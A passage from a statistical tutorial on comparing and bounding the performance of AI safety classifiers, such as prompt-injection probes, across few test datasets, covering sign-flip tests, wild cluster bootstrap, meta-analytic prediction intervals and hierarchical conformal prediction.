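Because these differences are so lopsided, one may prefer a test that does not assume they are normally distributed. Such tests produce a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no difference between the classifiers (the null hypothesis). By convention, a result is significant if the p-value is at most 5%.

The simplest is the sign test:

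1. Note which classifier did better on each source, and drop any ties.
2. Count the wins of the classifier with more wins.
3. Compute the probability of at least that many heads in as many fair coin tosses as there are sources left.
4. Double it, because either classifier could have come out ahead, and cap the result at 1.

Eight wins and nine losses give a p-value of 1. With 17 sources, one classifier would have to win on at least 13 for the difference to be significant.

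The sign test needs no assumption about the shape of the differences and gives the same answer whether they are measured in percentage points or log-odds. But it ignores their size, so a 37-point difference on BIPIA counts the same as a one-point difference on safeguard. Its null hypothesis is that each classifier is equally likely to win on a new source. This is a statement about the median difference, which can have the opposite sign from the mean. For example, the raw probe beats Fomin's small neural network by 0.9 points on average, mostly because of a 26-point lead on LLMail, but the network wins on 11 datasets, loses on four and ties on two.

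### The sign-flip test

The sign-flip test uses the sizes as well. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2025), in *Randomization Inference*, present it with the example of households observed before and after a change in policy. For two classifiers it works like this:

1. Compute the differences $d_1, \dots, d_G$ and the absolute value of their mean.
2. List all $2^G$ ways of assigning a plus or minus sign to the sources.
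3. For each assignment, multiply every difference by its source's sign and compute the absolute mean again.
4. The p-value is the share of assignments, including the original one, whose absolute mean is at least as large as the observed one.

The test assumes that the differences are independent and that, under the null hypothesis, each is distributed symmetrically around zero, so that +10 is as likely as −10. Given the sizes of the differences, every pattern of signs is then equally likely, so the observed pattern has at most a 5% chance of being among the most extreme 5%. This holds for any number of sources, even if the differences have unequal variances.

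Fomin's 17 differences have 131,072 possible sign patterns, and 11% of them give an absolute mean of 4.1 points or more. The t test gives a p-value of 12%, so its normality assumption makes little difference to the conclusion in this case.

The sign-flip test can give far too many false positives when the differences aren't symmetric. Suppose classifier B is one point better than A on 90% of sources and nine points worse on the other 10%, so the average difference is zero. As with the skewed recalls earlier, 53% of samples of six sources include none where B is worse. B then wins on all six, so the test's false positive rate is at least 53% instead of 5%. With 17 sources it is still at least 17%. Ritzwoller and colleagues explain that such tests are often approximately valid for a mean without symmetry, but that result holds for large samples. Fomin's differences look rather like this example,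 with many small losses for the raw probe and a few large wins.

### The smallest possible p-value

Reversing every sign leaves the absolute mean unchanged, so at least two sign patterns always match the observed result. The p-value therefore cannot be below $2/2^G$. The sign test has the same limit.

| Sources | Smallest two-sided p-value | Wins needed for 5% in the sign test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | impossible |
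| 4 | 12.5% | impossible |
| 5 | 6.25% | impossible |
| 6 | 3.1% | 6 |
| 8 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 9 |
| 17 | 0.0015% | 13 |

With five sources, neither test can give a significant result at the 5% level, even if one classifier catches everything and the other catches nothing. At least six sources are needed, and with six, the same classifier must win on all of them. If A truly beats B on 80% of sources, it has only a 26% chance of winning on all six. With 17 sources, it has a 76% chance of reaching the required 13 wins.

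The limit comes from the design of the test. Ronald Fisher's experiment of the 1930s had the same kind of limit. A colleague tasted eight cups of tea and had to pick out the four prepared in one particular way. There are 70 ways to choose four cups, so even a perfect performance has a p-value of 1/70. With five sources, the sign-flip test could in theory have an error rate of exactly 5% if it rejected with a probability of 80% whenever all five differences had the same sign, but few readers would accept a conclusion that depended on a random draw.

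The t test has no such limit. Three differences of 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 points give a p-value of about 0.01%. The p-value can be this small only because the test assumes the differences are normally distributed, and three values cannot support that assumption.

The sign-flip test also gives a confidence interval, which contains every value that can be subtracted from all the differences without making the test significant. With six sources, the test is significant at the 5% level only if all six differences have the same sign after the subtraction, so the 95% interval runs from the smallest original difference to the largest. For the six attack datasets, that is −2.1 to +14.2 points, compared with −0.5 to +15.3 for the t interval. With five sources or fewer, the test can never be significant at that level, so the 95% interval has no limits.

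### The wild cluster bootstrap

Economists usually compare groups with a regression, which can adjust for other variables, and for a small number of clusters many of them rely on the wild cluster bootstrap. Suppose a developer wants to know whether A is more accurate than B after allowing for the length of the text. Each item scores +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. A regression of the scores on length then has a constant term, which is A's adjusted advantage. To test whether it is zero:

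1. Fit the regression with the constant forced to zero. This imposes the null hypothesis. Compute each item's residual, the part of its score that the regression does not explain.
2. Draw +1 or −1 at random for each source, and multiply all the residuals from that source by it.
3. Add the results to the fitted values from step 1 to make a new set of scores.
4. Fit the full regression to the new scores and compute the t statistic of the constant, using a cluster-robust standard error.
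5. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of repeats with a t statistic at least as large, in absolute value, as the real one.

All items from a source get the same sign, which preserves any correlation between them. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend running the procedure almost every time, with at least 9,999 repeats, or with each possible sign pattern used once if there are fewer patterns than that. They also report that imposing the null hypothesis generally makes the results more accurate.

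Without length or any other variable in the regression, the fitted values in step 3 are all zero, so the residuals equal the scores. The wild cluster bootstrap is then a sign-flip test on the item-weighted differences. The version that skips the standard error in step 4 gives a p-value of about 17% for Fomin's weighted difference of 7.3 points.

#### What the method guarantees

Until recently, the theory behind the method assumed a large number of clusters, although people used it with as few as five. In *The Wild Bootstrap with a “Small” Number of “Large” Clusters*, Canay, Santos and Shaikh instead kept the number of clusters fixed and let the clusters grow. They proved that the version without a standard error then rejects a true null hypothesis no more often than its nominal level. The version with a standard error can exceed that level by at most $2^{1-G}$, which is 0.8 percentage points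 for eight clusters and 3.1 for six. Subtracting this amount from the nominal level corrects for the excess, but with six clusters it lowers a 5% level to 1.9%, which is below the smallest possible p-value, so the corrected test never rejects.

These results require that no cluster be negligibly small compared with the others, and that the explanatory variables be related to each other in much the same way in every cluster. The second requirement holds if the variables have the same distribution everywhere, but text length is distributed differently in emails than in one-line requests. Canay and colleagues suggest weakening this requirement by adding a separate constant for each cluster, but in this example those constants would absorb the difference the developer wants to test.

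For classifier comparisons, the most serious condition on the wild cluster bootstrap is that the true effect must be the same in every cluster. Canay and colleagues note that their assumptions fail if it varies, and A's advantage over B nearly always varies between sources. A separate result still applies to regressions in which the null hypothesis fixes every coefficient, such as the plain comparison without text length. In these regressions, the test is exact for any number of clusters if the errors are symmetric, including any error shared by a whole source. The wild cluster bootstrap is therefore as trustworthy as the sign-flip test for a plain comparison, and for the same reason, but this guarantee no longer applies once the regression includes other variables.

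#### Webb's weights

With random signs, six sources allow only 64 patterns. Matthew Webb proposed instead drawing each source's multiplier with equal probability from six values, $\pm\sqrt{1/2}$, $\pm 1$ and $\pm\sqrt{3/2}$, which gives 46,656 patterns. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, these multipliers work almost as well as random signs for most numbers of clusters, and sometimes much better when there are very few.

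The proof by Canay and colleagues does not cover Webb's weights. Symmetry implies that a difference of +10 is as likely as −10, but not that either is as likely as ±12.2, which Webb's weights can also produce. If A leads by exactly the same margin on five sources, random signs give a p-value of 6.25%, and Webb's weights (without a standard error) give 2.5%. If the size of the margin were fixed and its direction random, all five sources would favor the same classifier 6.25% of the time, so a test at the 5% level using Webb's weights would reject slightly too often. The error is small in this case, but the weights do not supply the information a sixth source would, and a significant result from five sources needs a note that it depends on Webb's weights.

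#### Where it fails

Canay and colleagues tested the method in simulations with four to eight clusters and a nominal level of 10%. With similar clusters, a separate constant for each and at least five clusters, the version that doesn't divide by a standard error rejected a true hypothesis between 6% and 10% of the time. With dissimilar clusters the rate reached 18%, and without the separate constants it reached 39%. Dividing by a standard error helped in most, but not all, of the cases with dissimilar clusters.

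Canay and colleagues also reanalysed a study of the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1960 that used data from 19 provinces. For one of its hypotheses, with a constant for each province, the cluster-robust t test gives a p-value of 0.9%. The wild cluster bootstrap gives 4.6% without a standard error and 8.1% with one. The provinces differed greatly (one of the relevant quantities was 80 times as large in Beijing as in Tianjin), so they advise caution about the bootstrap results too.

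The method “fails dramatically” when the variable of interest is present in only a few clusters (MacKinnon and Webb, 2016, *The Subcluster Wild Bootstrap for Few (Treated) Clusters*). With a single such cluster, the test may almost never reject, because a larger real t statistic also makes the bootstrap statistics more spread out. The bootstrap distribution then often has two peaks. A developer would face this problem when testing whether A's advantage is greater on multilingual attacks if Yanismiraoui is the only multilingual source.

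Very unequal source sizes are another danger. Chiang and colleagues prove that the wild cluster bootstrap fails under the same heavy-tailed cluster sizes as the cluster bootstrap. If the differences are symmetric, the plain comparison is still exact, whatever the sizes. Without symmetry, an analyst has to rely on large-sample theory, which does not hold for such data.

*Wild Bootstrap Inference for Instrumental Variables Regressions with Weak and Few Clusters* (Wang and Zhang, 2022) shows that wild bootstrap tests for a related kind of regression can detect an effect with as few as five informative clusters at the 10% level and six at the 5% level. The sign-flip test has the same minimums.

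### Choosing the best of several classifiers

Developers often test ten variants and report the winner. The winner's average is then too high as an estimate of its true performance, because it probably won partly by luck on these particular sources. Suppose several equally good classifiers vary independently from source to source, with the same spread that the raw and SAE probes imply. The expected overestimate for the winner is:

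| Classifiers compared | 6 sources | 17 sources |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 4.7 points | 2.8 points |

Small design choices can matter more than this on single sources. Reading the activations at the end of the whole prompt instead of the end of the user's message would have raised the recall of Fomin's raw probe on HarmBench from 43% to 65% and lowered it on LLMail from 71% to 29%. A developer who compares both positions on the held-out sources, or tunes anything else on them, can end up choosing what suits those particular sources. Fomin followed good practice by keeping the last layer as the default for Llama, even though layer 27 had a higher weighted accuracy (82.3% versus 81.8%).

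Testing every pair makes false positives likely. Ten classifiers form 45 pairs, and if all ten are equally good, the chance that at least one pair differs significantly at the 5% level is more than half. The standard correction divides 5% by the number of tests, but the sign-flip test cannot reach the resulting level of 0.11% with fewer than 11 sources.

A better option with few sources is to pick a baseline classifier in advance and test all the others against it together. Each source has a list of differences, one for each other classifier, and a single random sign applies to the whole list. For every sign pattern, one computes each classifier's mean difference across sources and records the largest absolute value. A classifier's p-value is the share of patterns for which this largest value is at least as great as the classifier's own observed absolute mean. Ritzwoller and colleagues note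 that the sign-flip argument carries over to lists, provided that each list is as likely as the same list with every sign reversed. The smallest possible p-value is still $2/2^G$, so six sources can be enough for a p-value below 0.05.

### When the difference is not significant

The interval for the difference in accuracy between the raw and SAE probes includes zero, but it also includes a 9-point advantage for the raw probe, so the comparison does not show that they are equally accurate. If the true advantage were 4.1 points and the differences were normal with a standard deviation of 10.6, a t test with 17 sources would detect it only about a third of the time. With five sources, the sign-flip test can never find a significant difference, so a nonsignificant result provides no evidence about whether two classifiers differ.

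To argue that two classifiers are practically equal, a developer should first choose the largest difference that would not matter, such as 2 points. The data support equality at the 5% level if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within ±2 points. For the raw probe and the neural network, that interval is −2.3 to +4.0, so even this much closer pair fails. Two classifiers as variable as the raw and SAE probes would need over 70 sources to pass, even if the observed difference were zero.

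Two classifiers with equal average accuracy can still differ greatly on single sources. When Fomin removed dataset-identifying directions, overall accuracy fell by only 1.75 points, but accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Fomin compared the overall loss with the loss from removing random directions and reports a p-value below $10^{-10}$. The p-value reflects how little the results varied between ten random choices of directions, and it does not account for the choice of datasets. The remedy is a poor choice for someone who mainly expects injections in tool outputs, but it may well suit someone who mainly expects them in emails.

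## Predicting performance on the next source

The t and bootstrap intervals describe average performance across sources, but a deployer who expects a new kind of attack needs a range for performance on a single new source. Testing on more sources narrows this range too, but the spread between sources limits how narrow it can get.

### The normal prediction interval

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the result on one further source. The simplest version assumes that all source-level results, including the next one, are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\omega^2$. This variance covers both true differences between sources and the luck of which items each source supplied. The derivation has three steps:

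1. The next result $r_{G+1}$ has variance $\omega^2$, and the average $\bar r$ of the $G$ tested sources has variance $\omega^2/G$.
2. The two are independent, so their difference has variance $\omega^2(1 + 1/G)$.
3. Nobody knows $\omega$, so the sample standard deviation $s$ replaces it, and the t distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom allows for the error in $s$.

The interval is therefore

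$$\bar r \pm t_{G-1}\, s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{G}}.$$

For the six attack datasets, the half-width is $2.57 \times 21.2 \times 1.08 = 59$ points, and the interval runs from 14% to 132%. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so the interval is effectively 14% to 100%. The same calculation on the log-odds scale gives 4% to 99.8%.

The prediction interval is always $\sqrt{G+1}$ times as wide as the t interval for the average. The table shows both half-widths for a standard deviation of 21.2 points.

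| Sources | Half-width, average source | Half-width, next source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53 | 105 |
| 6 | 22 | 59 |
| 10 | 15 | 50 |
| 20 | 10 | 46 |
| 100 | 4 | 42 |
| No limit | 0 | 42 |

Other metrics give equally wide ranges. On the log-odds scale, the five all-benign datasets give a prediction interval of 0.04% to 78% for the false positive rate on a sixth. For the baseline deception probe that Natarajan and colleagues tested on ten datasets, the interval for the AUC on an eleventh is 0.30 to above 1. That range includes chance performance (0.5) and lower values, at which the probe would rank most pairs of deceptive and honest examples in the wrong order.

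### What a range of 14% to 100% means

A prediction interval of 0% to 100% is a useful result, even though recall must always fall in that range, because it shows how limited the evidence is. With only six datasets, whose recalls range from 43% to 99%, we cannot rule out that the probe will miss most attacks of the next kind. Someone who reads only the average of 73%, or its interval of 51% to 95%, would probably not guess this.

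The table also shows that more testing could narrow the range from 59 points to 42 at best, the width that would remain if $\mu$ and $\omega$ were known exactly. The range can narrow further only if the classifier becomes more consistent across sources, or if the deployer knows something that distinguishes the next source from the rest.

Deployers often have a minimum recall in mind, and the probability of falling below it is then more useful than an interval. The same t distribution gives an 18% chance that recall on the next source is below 50%, or 23% if the calculation uses log-odds. For comparison, recall is below 50% on one of the six tested sources. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) recommends this kind of summary in medicine, where the question is how likely a treatment is to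 do harm in a new setting. It also cites a survey of medical reviews with a clearly beneficial or harmful average effect. In about 70% of these reviews, the prediction interval included no effect or an effect in the opposite direction.

An upper end of 132% shows that the normal distribution fits badly, which casts some doubt on the lower end too. But prediction intervals can still have good coverage when skew makes an interval for the average unreliable. In the earlier example, a classifier catches about 99% of attacks from nine in ten sources and almost none from the rest. With six sources, the interval for average recall has at most 47% coverage, while the prediction interval has over 90%. A sample with no bad source gives a narrow prediction interval that is still right for nine sources in ten, and a sample with a bad source gives one wide enough to include everything. However, that coverage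 is calculated over all possible samples. A developer who has seen six good results has a narrow interval and a 10% chance that the next source falls far outside it.

### Random-effects meta-analysis

The normal prediction interval treats all source-level results as equally precise, which does no harm when each source has hundreds of items. With 20 items per source, much of the spread in observed recall is item-level noise, so an interval based on $s$ is too wide for the next source's true recall.

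Medical researchers face this problem when they combine clinical trials of different sizes, and their standard tool is random-effects meta-analysis. With sources in place of trials, the model is

$$r_i = \theta_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \theta_i = \mu + u_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0, \sigma_i^2), \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \tau^2).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the true recall on source $i$, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the item-level variance, which the analyst computes from the number of items and treats as known. The goal is to predict $\theta_{G+1}$, the true recall on a new source. This prediction depends heavily on the estimate of $\tau^2$, the between-source variance.

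#### Two estimators of the between-source variance

DerSimonian and Laird's estimator starts from Cochran's $Q$, a weighted sum of squared deviations:

$$Q = \sum_i v_i (r_i - \bar r_v)^2, \qquad v_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\bar r_v$ is the average of the results with weights $v_i$. If true recall were the same everywhere, $Q$ would be $G-1$ on average. Any excess suggests real variation, and rescaling the excess gives

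$$\hat\tau^2_{DL} = \max\left[0,\; \frac{Q - (G-1)}{\sum v_i - \sum v_i^2 / \sum v_i}\right].$$

REML (restricted maximum likelihood) instead estimates $\tau^2$ as the value that makes the observed spread most probable, after allowing for estimating the mean from the same data. It weights each source by $1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$, so the weights and $\tau^2$ must be estimated together, by iteration. If all sources have the same item-level variance $\sigma^2$, both estimators reduce to $s^2 - \sigma^2$, or to zero if that is negative.

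With few sources, both estimators return zero quite often even when recall varies between sources. With 20 items per source and an average recall of 75%, item-level noise in each source's measured recall has a standard deviation of 9.7 points. If true recall varies between sources by the same amount, then in about 22% of tests with six sources, the observed spread will be smaller than expected from item-level noise alone and both estimators will return zero. This happens in 39% of tests with three sources and 4% of tests with 20.

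An estimate of zero between-source variance from a few small sources is weak evidence that the sources don't differ. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) analyzes six comparisons of a blood thinner with placebo or another control. The estimated between-study variance is 0.000, but its 95% confidence interval extends to 0.667, or a standard deviation of about 0.8 in log-odds.

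The two estimators can also differ widely when sources vary in size. For the six attack datasets, the between-source standard deviation is 21.1 points under REML and 15.6 under DerSimonian–Laird. In log-odds, the figures are 1.7 and 0.55. The DerSimonian–Laird estimate is lower on the log-odds scale because the $v_i$ ignore $\tau^2$, which gives LLMail and Mosscap 90% of the weight in $Q$, and their recalls happen to be close. The same coincidence made the clustered standard error of the pooled recall too small. REML weights the sources almost equally here, so it is the better choice for tests with a few very large sources.

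#### The Hartung–Knapp correction

The usual standard error of the estimated mean $\hat\mu$ is $1/\sqrt{\sum w_i}$, with $w_i = 1/(\sigma_i^2 + \hat\tau^2)$. It takes $\hat\tau^2$ as if it were the true value. Noma and Schwarzer found that intervals using this standard error and the multiplier 1.96 covered the average effect much too rarely with few studies, whichever estimator of $\tau^2$ they used. Hartung and Knapp's correction measures the spread of the results directly:

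$$\widehat{\text{Var}}_{HK}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{G-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_i w_i (r_i - \hat\mu)^2}{\sum_i w_i},$$

and takes its multiplier from the t distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom. With equal weights this is $s^2/G$, so the corrected interval is the familiar t interval from source-level results. For the six attack datasets it again runs from 51% to 95%.

Kronthaler and Held found that the corrected interval usually reaches 95% coverage when studies are equally large. In simulations where one or two studies were ten times as large as the rest, coverage could fall below 95%. This occurred with 20 or fewer studies when 30% of the variance was between studies, with ten or fewer when 60% was, and only with three studies when 90% was. For the six attack datasets, more than 99% of the variance is between datasets, so unequal sizes should matter little.

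#### The Higgins–Thompson–Spiegelhalter interval

Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter proposed the most common prediction interval in meta-analysis:

$$\hat\mu \pm t_{G-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + \widehat{\text{SE}}(\hat\mu)^2}.$$

Like the normal prediction interval, it combines the new source's deviation from the mean with the error in the estimated mean. The $G-2$ degrees of freedom roughly account for estimating two quantities. Other versions use $G-1$, or put the Hartung–Knapp variance under the square root.

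| Method, six attack datasets | 95% interval, recall scale | 95% interval, log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prediction interval | 14% to 132% | 4% to 99.8% |
| Higgins–Thompson–Spiegelhalter, REML | 10% to 136% | 3% to 99.9% |
| Higgins–Thompson–Spiegelhalter, DerSimonian–Laird | 26% to 120% | 43% to 95% |

The last interval on the log-odds scale is too narrow. It excludes the recall on InjecAgent and, narrowly, on HarmBench, so two of the six sources already tested fall outside a range that should contain 95% of new ones. An analyst who accepts a program's default estimator could easily publish this interval.

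The formula is also weak when $\hat\tau^2$ is zero, because only the error in the mean remains under the root and the prediction interval becomes little more than a confidence interval for the average. In Noma and Schwarzer's blood thinner example, the formula gives an interval of 0.24 to 0.59 for the stroke odds ratio in a new study. Their own method, which allows for the true $\tau^2$ being above zero, gives 0.20 to 0.77.

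### Allowing for uncertainty in the between-source variance

The newer methods replace the single estimate of $\tau^2$ with a whole range of plausible values. They use a confidence distribution, which collects the confidence intervals at every level into one distribution, with no prior needed. Noma and Schwarzer's version works like this:

1. Compute $Q$ from the data.
2. For each candidate value of $\tau^2$, compute the probability that $Q$ would be larger than the observed value. As the candidate increases, this probability rises towards 1, and it serves as the cumulative distribution of $\tau^2$.
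3. Draw a value of $\tau^2$ from that distribution.
4. Given this value, draw a mean $\mu$ from a normal distribution around the weighted average.
5. Draw a new true result from a normal distribution with that mean and variance.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

If the sources are equally large and item-level noise is negligible, the result is exactly the normal prediction interval. The added complexity is therefore useful mainly when sources are small.

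The method builds on *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa, 2018), which draws $\tau^2$ the same way but adds the error in the mean as a separate t-distributed term. Kronthaler and Held weight the sources in $Q$ by $1/(\sigma_i^2+\tau^2)$ and combine them so that the interval can be asymmetric if the results are.

#### Coverage by number of studies

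All three papers simulated many meta-analyses and counted how often a nominal 95% prediction interval contained the true effect in a new study.

| Studies | Higgins–Thompson–Spiegelhalter | Confidence-distribution methods |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | too high in some settings, 91% in another | mostly near 95%; 93.6% in Nagashima and colleagues' hardest case |
| 5 to 20 | often about 90%; near 95% if most variance is between studies and study sizes are similar | near 95%, sometimes slightly above |
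| 25 | adequate according to Nagashima and colleagues | near 95% |
| 50 | still somewhat low at modest heterogeneity, according to Kronthaler and Held | near 95% |

In the main simulations by Nagashima and colleagues, with 3 to 25 studies of very unequal precision, the Higgins–Thompson–Spiegelhalter interval with the DerSimonian–Laird estimator had about 90% coverage. For versions with REML and the Hartung–Knapp variance, coverage was between 86.0% and 93.3% when about 30% of the variance was between studies, and close to 95% when at least 88% was. Coverage of their proposed bootstrap interval fell below 95% only with three studies and the smallest between-study variance.

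Average coverage also hides differences between individual intervals. In Kronthaler and Held's simulated meta-analyses with modest heterogeneity, individual Higgins–Thompson–Spiegelhalter intervals often fell into two groups, one containing about 95% of future effects and the other only about half. The second group probably consists mostly of cases where the estimate of $\tau^2$ was at or near zero. An analyst with only one dataset cannot tell which group an interval belongs to.

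Noma and Schwarzer simulated 4 to 20 studies and found that their method's coverage generally matched or exceeded that of the 2018 bootstrap. Their method's intervals were slightly wider, and sometimes a little too conservative when heterogeneity was low. Coverage of the older intervals was much too low, especially with five studies.

Safety classifiers tested on large datasets match the most favourable conditions in these simulations, because nearly all the variance is between sources. With five or more such sources, the normal prediction interval or the Higgins–Thompson–Spiegelhalter interval with REML should be about right, provided that true results are roughly normal. That condition matters more here than the choice of method. Kronthaler and Held also simulated a skewed distribution of true effects, and coverage of the confidence-distribution methods dropped only slightly. However, recalls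 that are mostly just below 100% but occasionally far lower are much further from normal than anything they simulated.

Tests with small sources benefit most from the newer methods, which are available in free software. Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2021) describe *pimeta*, an R package that needs only the results and their standard errors, and Noma and Schwarzer provide a similar one. Six sources provide little information about $\tau$, whichever method is used. The methods' intervals reflect this uncertainty, and a narrower interval would need evidence about $\tau$ from other tests.

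### The worst source as a lower bound

There is also a lower bound that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. If the six tested sources and the next one are exchangeable, each of the seven is equally likely to have the lowest recall. The next source is therefore the worst with probability 1/7, or less if ties are possible. In general,

$$P\bigl(r_{G+1} < \min(r_1, \dots, r_G)\bigr) \le \frac{1}{G+1}.$$

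HarmBench has the lowest recall of the six, so 42.8% is a lower bound for the next source with 86% confidence. A 95% bound requires $1/(G+1)$ to be at most 5%, which takes at least 19 sources. A developer who wants to ignore the worst result and use the second-lowest as a 95% bound needs at least 39. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, use the same ranking argument for two-sided ranges, which also take 39 observations at the 95% level.

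The bound is the same for recall and log-odds, because changing the scale does not change which source is worst. This makes it a useful check on the normal prediction interval. At 86% confidence, the normal method gives a lower bound of 46% on the recall scale and 33% on the log-odds scale, one above and one below HarmBench's 42.8%. At 95% confidence, it gives 27% and 10%. Six sources provide no direct evidence about results that rare, so these two figures depend mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution, which helps explain why they differ so much.

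The same argument gives an upper bound for false positives. The highest rate on the five all-benign datasets was 17.4%, on the Enron emails, so the rate on a sixth will be at most 17.4% with 83% confidence.

The argument applies exactly to a finished classifier tested on outside sources. After a leave-one-source-out evaluation, the bound is approximate because the final classifier has trained on one more source than each classifier tested. The bound is probably conservative, since an extra training source should usually help, but this is not guaranteed.

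#### Why 59 sources

If someone repeatedly drew six sources, noted the lowest recall and then drew a seventh, the seventh source's recall would be above that lowest value in about 86% of repeats. This does not mean that 86% of all sources have a recall above 42.8%. That share could be much lower if these six sources happened to be easy.

A developer may want to be 95% sure that at least 95% of sources exceed the observed minimum. If the tested sources are independent draws from one population, this claim fails only when all $G$ of them come from the best 95% of that population, which has probability $0.95^G$. That probability first drops below 5% at $G = 59$, so the developer needs at least 59 sources.

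| Sources | Chance that the next one is below the worst | Share of sources above the worst, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | up to 25% | at least 37% |
| 6 | up to 14% | at least 61% |
| 10 | up to 9% | at least 74% |
| 19 | up to 5% | at least 85% |
| 59 | up to 2% | at least 95% |

So the six attack datasets support the claim that at least 61% of sources have a recall above 42.8%. This claim is weak, but it rests on fewer assumptions than any other claim about the next source. Neither column applies to an attacker who has studied the classifier.

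### Conformal prediction for grouped data

The worst-source bound takes the classifier's threshold as given, but conformal prediction can be used to choose a threshold that reaches a required recall. The standard method scores labelled items not used in training, called calibration items, and sets a cutoff that a new item will pass with, say, 95% probability. It assumes nothing about the distribution of the scores, but it does assume that the new item is exchangeable with the calibration items. An item from a new source is not exchangeable with them, because items from the same source resemble each other.

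Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, solve this with hierarchical conformal prediction. They assume that the sources are exchangeable and that the items within each source are exchangeable. Each of the $K$ calibration sources gets a weight of $1/(K+1)$, shared equally among its items. The remaining $1/(K+1)$ represents the new source, and the method assigns it the worst possible score because the source's actual scores are unseen.

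For recall, this leads to a simple rule. Let $R_k(c)$ be the recall on calibration source $k$ at threshold $c$. To guarantee that the classifier flags a malicious item from a new source with probability at least $1-\alpha$, use the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k(c) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The average recall on the calibration sources must therefore be at least $(1-\alpha)(K+1)/K$, somewhat more than the recall one wants to guarantee.

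| Calibration sources | Average recall needed to guarantee 80% | Average recall needed to guarantee 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 93.3% | impossible |
| 10 | 88.0% | impossible |
| 19 | 84.2% | 100% |
| 39 | 82.1% | 97.4% |
| 99 | 80.8% | 96.0% |

"Impossible" means that only a threshold that flags everything has the guarantee. With six sources, no useful threshold can guarantee more than 86%. The worst-source bound has the same limit for the same reason. With 19 sources, a 95% guarantee is possible, but the threshold must catch every malicious item in all 19, which would probably raise the false positive rate beyond what users accept.

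#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers one random item from one random new source, so in effect it concerns average recall across sources, without assuming normality. Recall can still fall below 95% on some new sources, or even on most of them. For example, a classifier that catches everything from 19 sources in 20 and nothing from the twentieth meets a 95% guarantee. A deployer concerned about sources like the twentieth needs the worst-source bound or a prediction interval.

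#### The cost with few groups

A developer who skips the correction and picks the threshold at which average recall on the calibration sources is 95% gets a weaker guarantee. Dunn and colleagues call this approach CDF pooling and show that it reaches the intended level as the number of groups grows. Lee and colleagues prove that with $K$ calibration groups the coverage is at least $(1-\alpha)K/(K+1)$. With six sources and a target of 95%, the guaranteed coverage is only 81%.

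Lee and colleagues compared the methods in simulations of a regression problem with a target of 80%, using half of the groups for calibration.

| Method | Coverage, 10 calibration groups | Width | Coverage, 50 calibration groups | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical conformal | 85.5% | 5.4 | 81.3% | 3.8 |
| CDF pooling | 76.6% | 4.4 | 79.5% | 3.7 |
| One random item per group | 81.8% | 4.8 | 80.5% | 3.9 |

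With 10 groups, the corrected method's intervals were 24% wider than those from CDF pooling, and their coverage was above the target. With 50 groups, the two methods were almost the same. Taking one random item per group restores ordinary exchangeability, and its coverage was close to the target in both cases, but it discards most of the data, so the result depends heavily on which items are drawn. Dunn and colleagues found that CDF pooling's coverage was below the target with up to about 35 groups in one set of simulations with a 90% target.

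Calibration also leaves fewer sources for training, since the classifier must not have trained on the sources used to calibrate it. Fomin's collection has 12 sources with malicious items. Setting aside six of them for calibration would leave six for training and still could not support a guarantee above 86%. Lee and colleagues also describe versions that avoid a fixed split but need more computation.

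#### A few labels from the new source

Sometimes a deployer has a few labelled items from the new source, such as the first attacks that analysts confirmed. The standard method cannot use them. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends it so that some of these items help adapt the scores to the new source and the others join the calibration data. Because the new source has only a few items so far, the method treats it as having the size of a randomly chosen reference source, which restores the symmetry that the proof needs. The guarantee is still an average over possible new sources.

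If the labelled items are a random sample of the attacks from that source, a deployer can estimate recall directly from them. With 100 items and a recall of about 75%, the ordinary interval for a proportion is roughly ±9 points, compared with ±59 for the prediction interval from the six attack datasets. Once a new source has appeared, a deployer can therefore learn more about it from a day of labelling than from any calculation based on the old sources.

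## Bringing in between-source variance from outside the test

A test on one source gives no information about how much performance varies between sources, and a test on two to five gives very little. If source-level results are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.45 to 32 times the observed one with two sources, from 0.52 to 6.3 times with three, and from 0.60 to 2.9 times with five. A developer with so few sources has to get the between-source variance from earlier tests or from a prior distribution in a Bayesian model.

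### Borrowing a standard deviation

Suppose an earlier test, the pilot, used $G_0$ sources and found a standard deviation of $s_0$, while the new test has $G$ sources and a standard deviation of $s$. If the true spread is the same in both, one can pool the two estimates:

$$s_p^2 = \frac{(G_0-1)\,s_0^2 + (G-1)\,s^2}{G_0+G-2}, \qquad \text{interval} = \bar r \pm t_{G_0+G-2}\,\frac{s_p}{\sqrt G}.$$

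The average $\bar r$ still comes only from the new test. The pilot adds degrees of freedom, which matter most when $G$ is very small. Wu and Maslowski's two recalls for Phi-4-mini gave a t interval of 33% ± 195 points. Pooling the spread of those recalls with that of Fomin's six attack datasets raises the degrees of freedom from one to six and narrows the interval to 33% ± 37 points. The narrower interval is slightly optimistic because both collections include LLMail, so their results are not quite independent.

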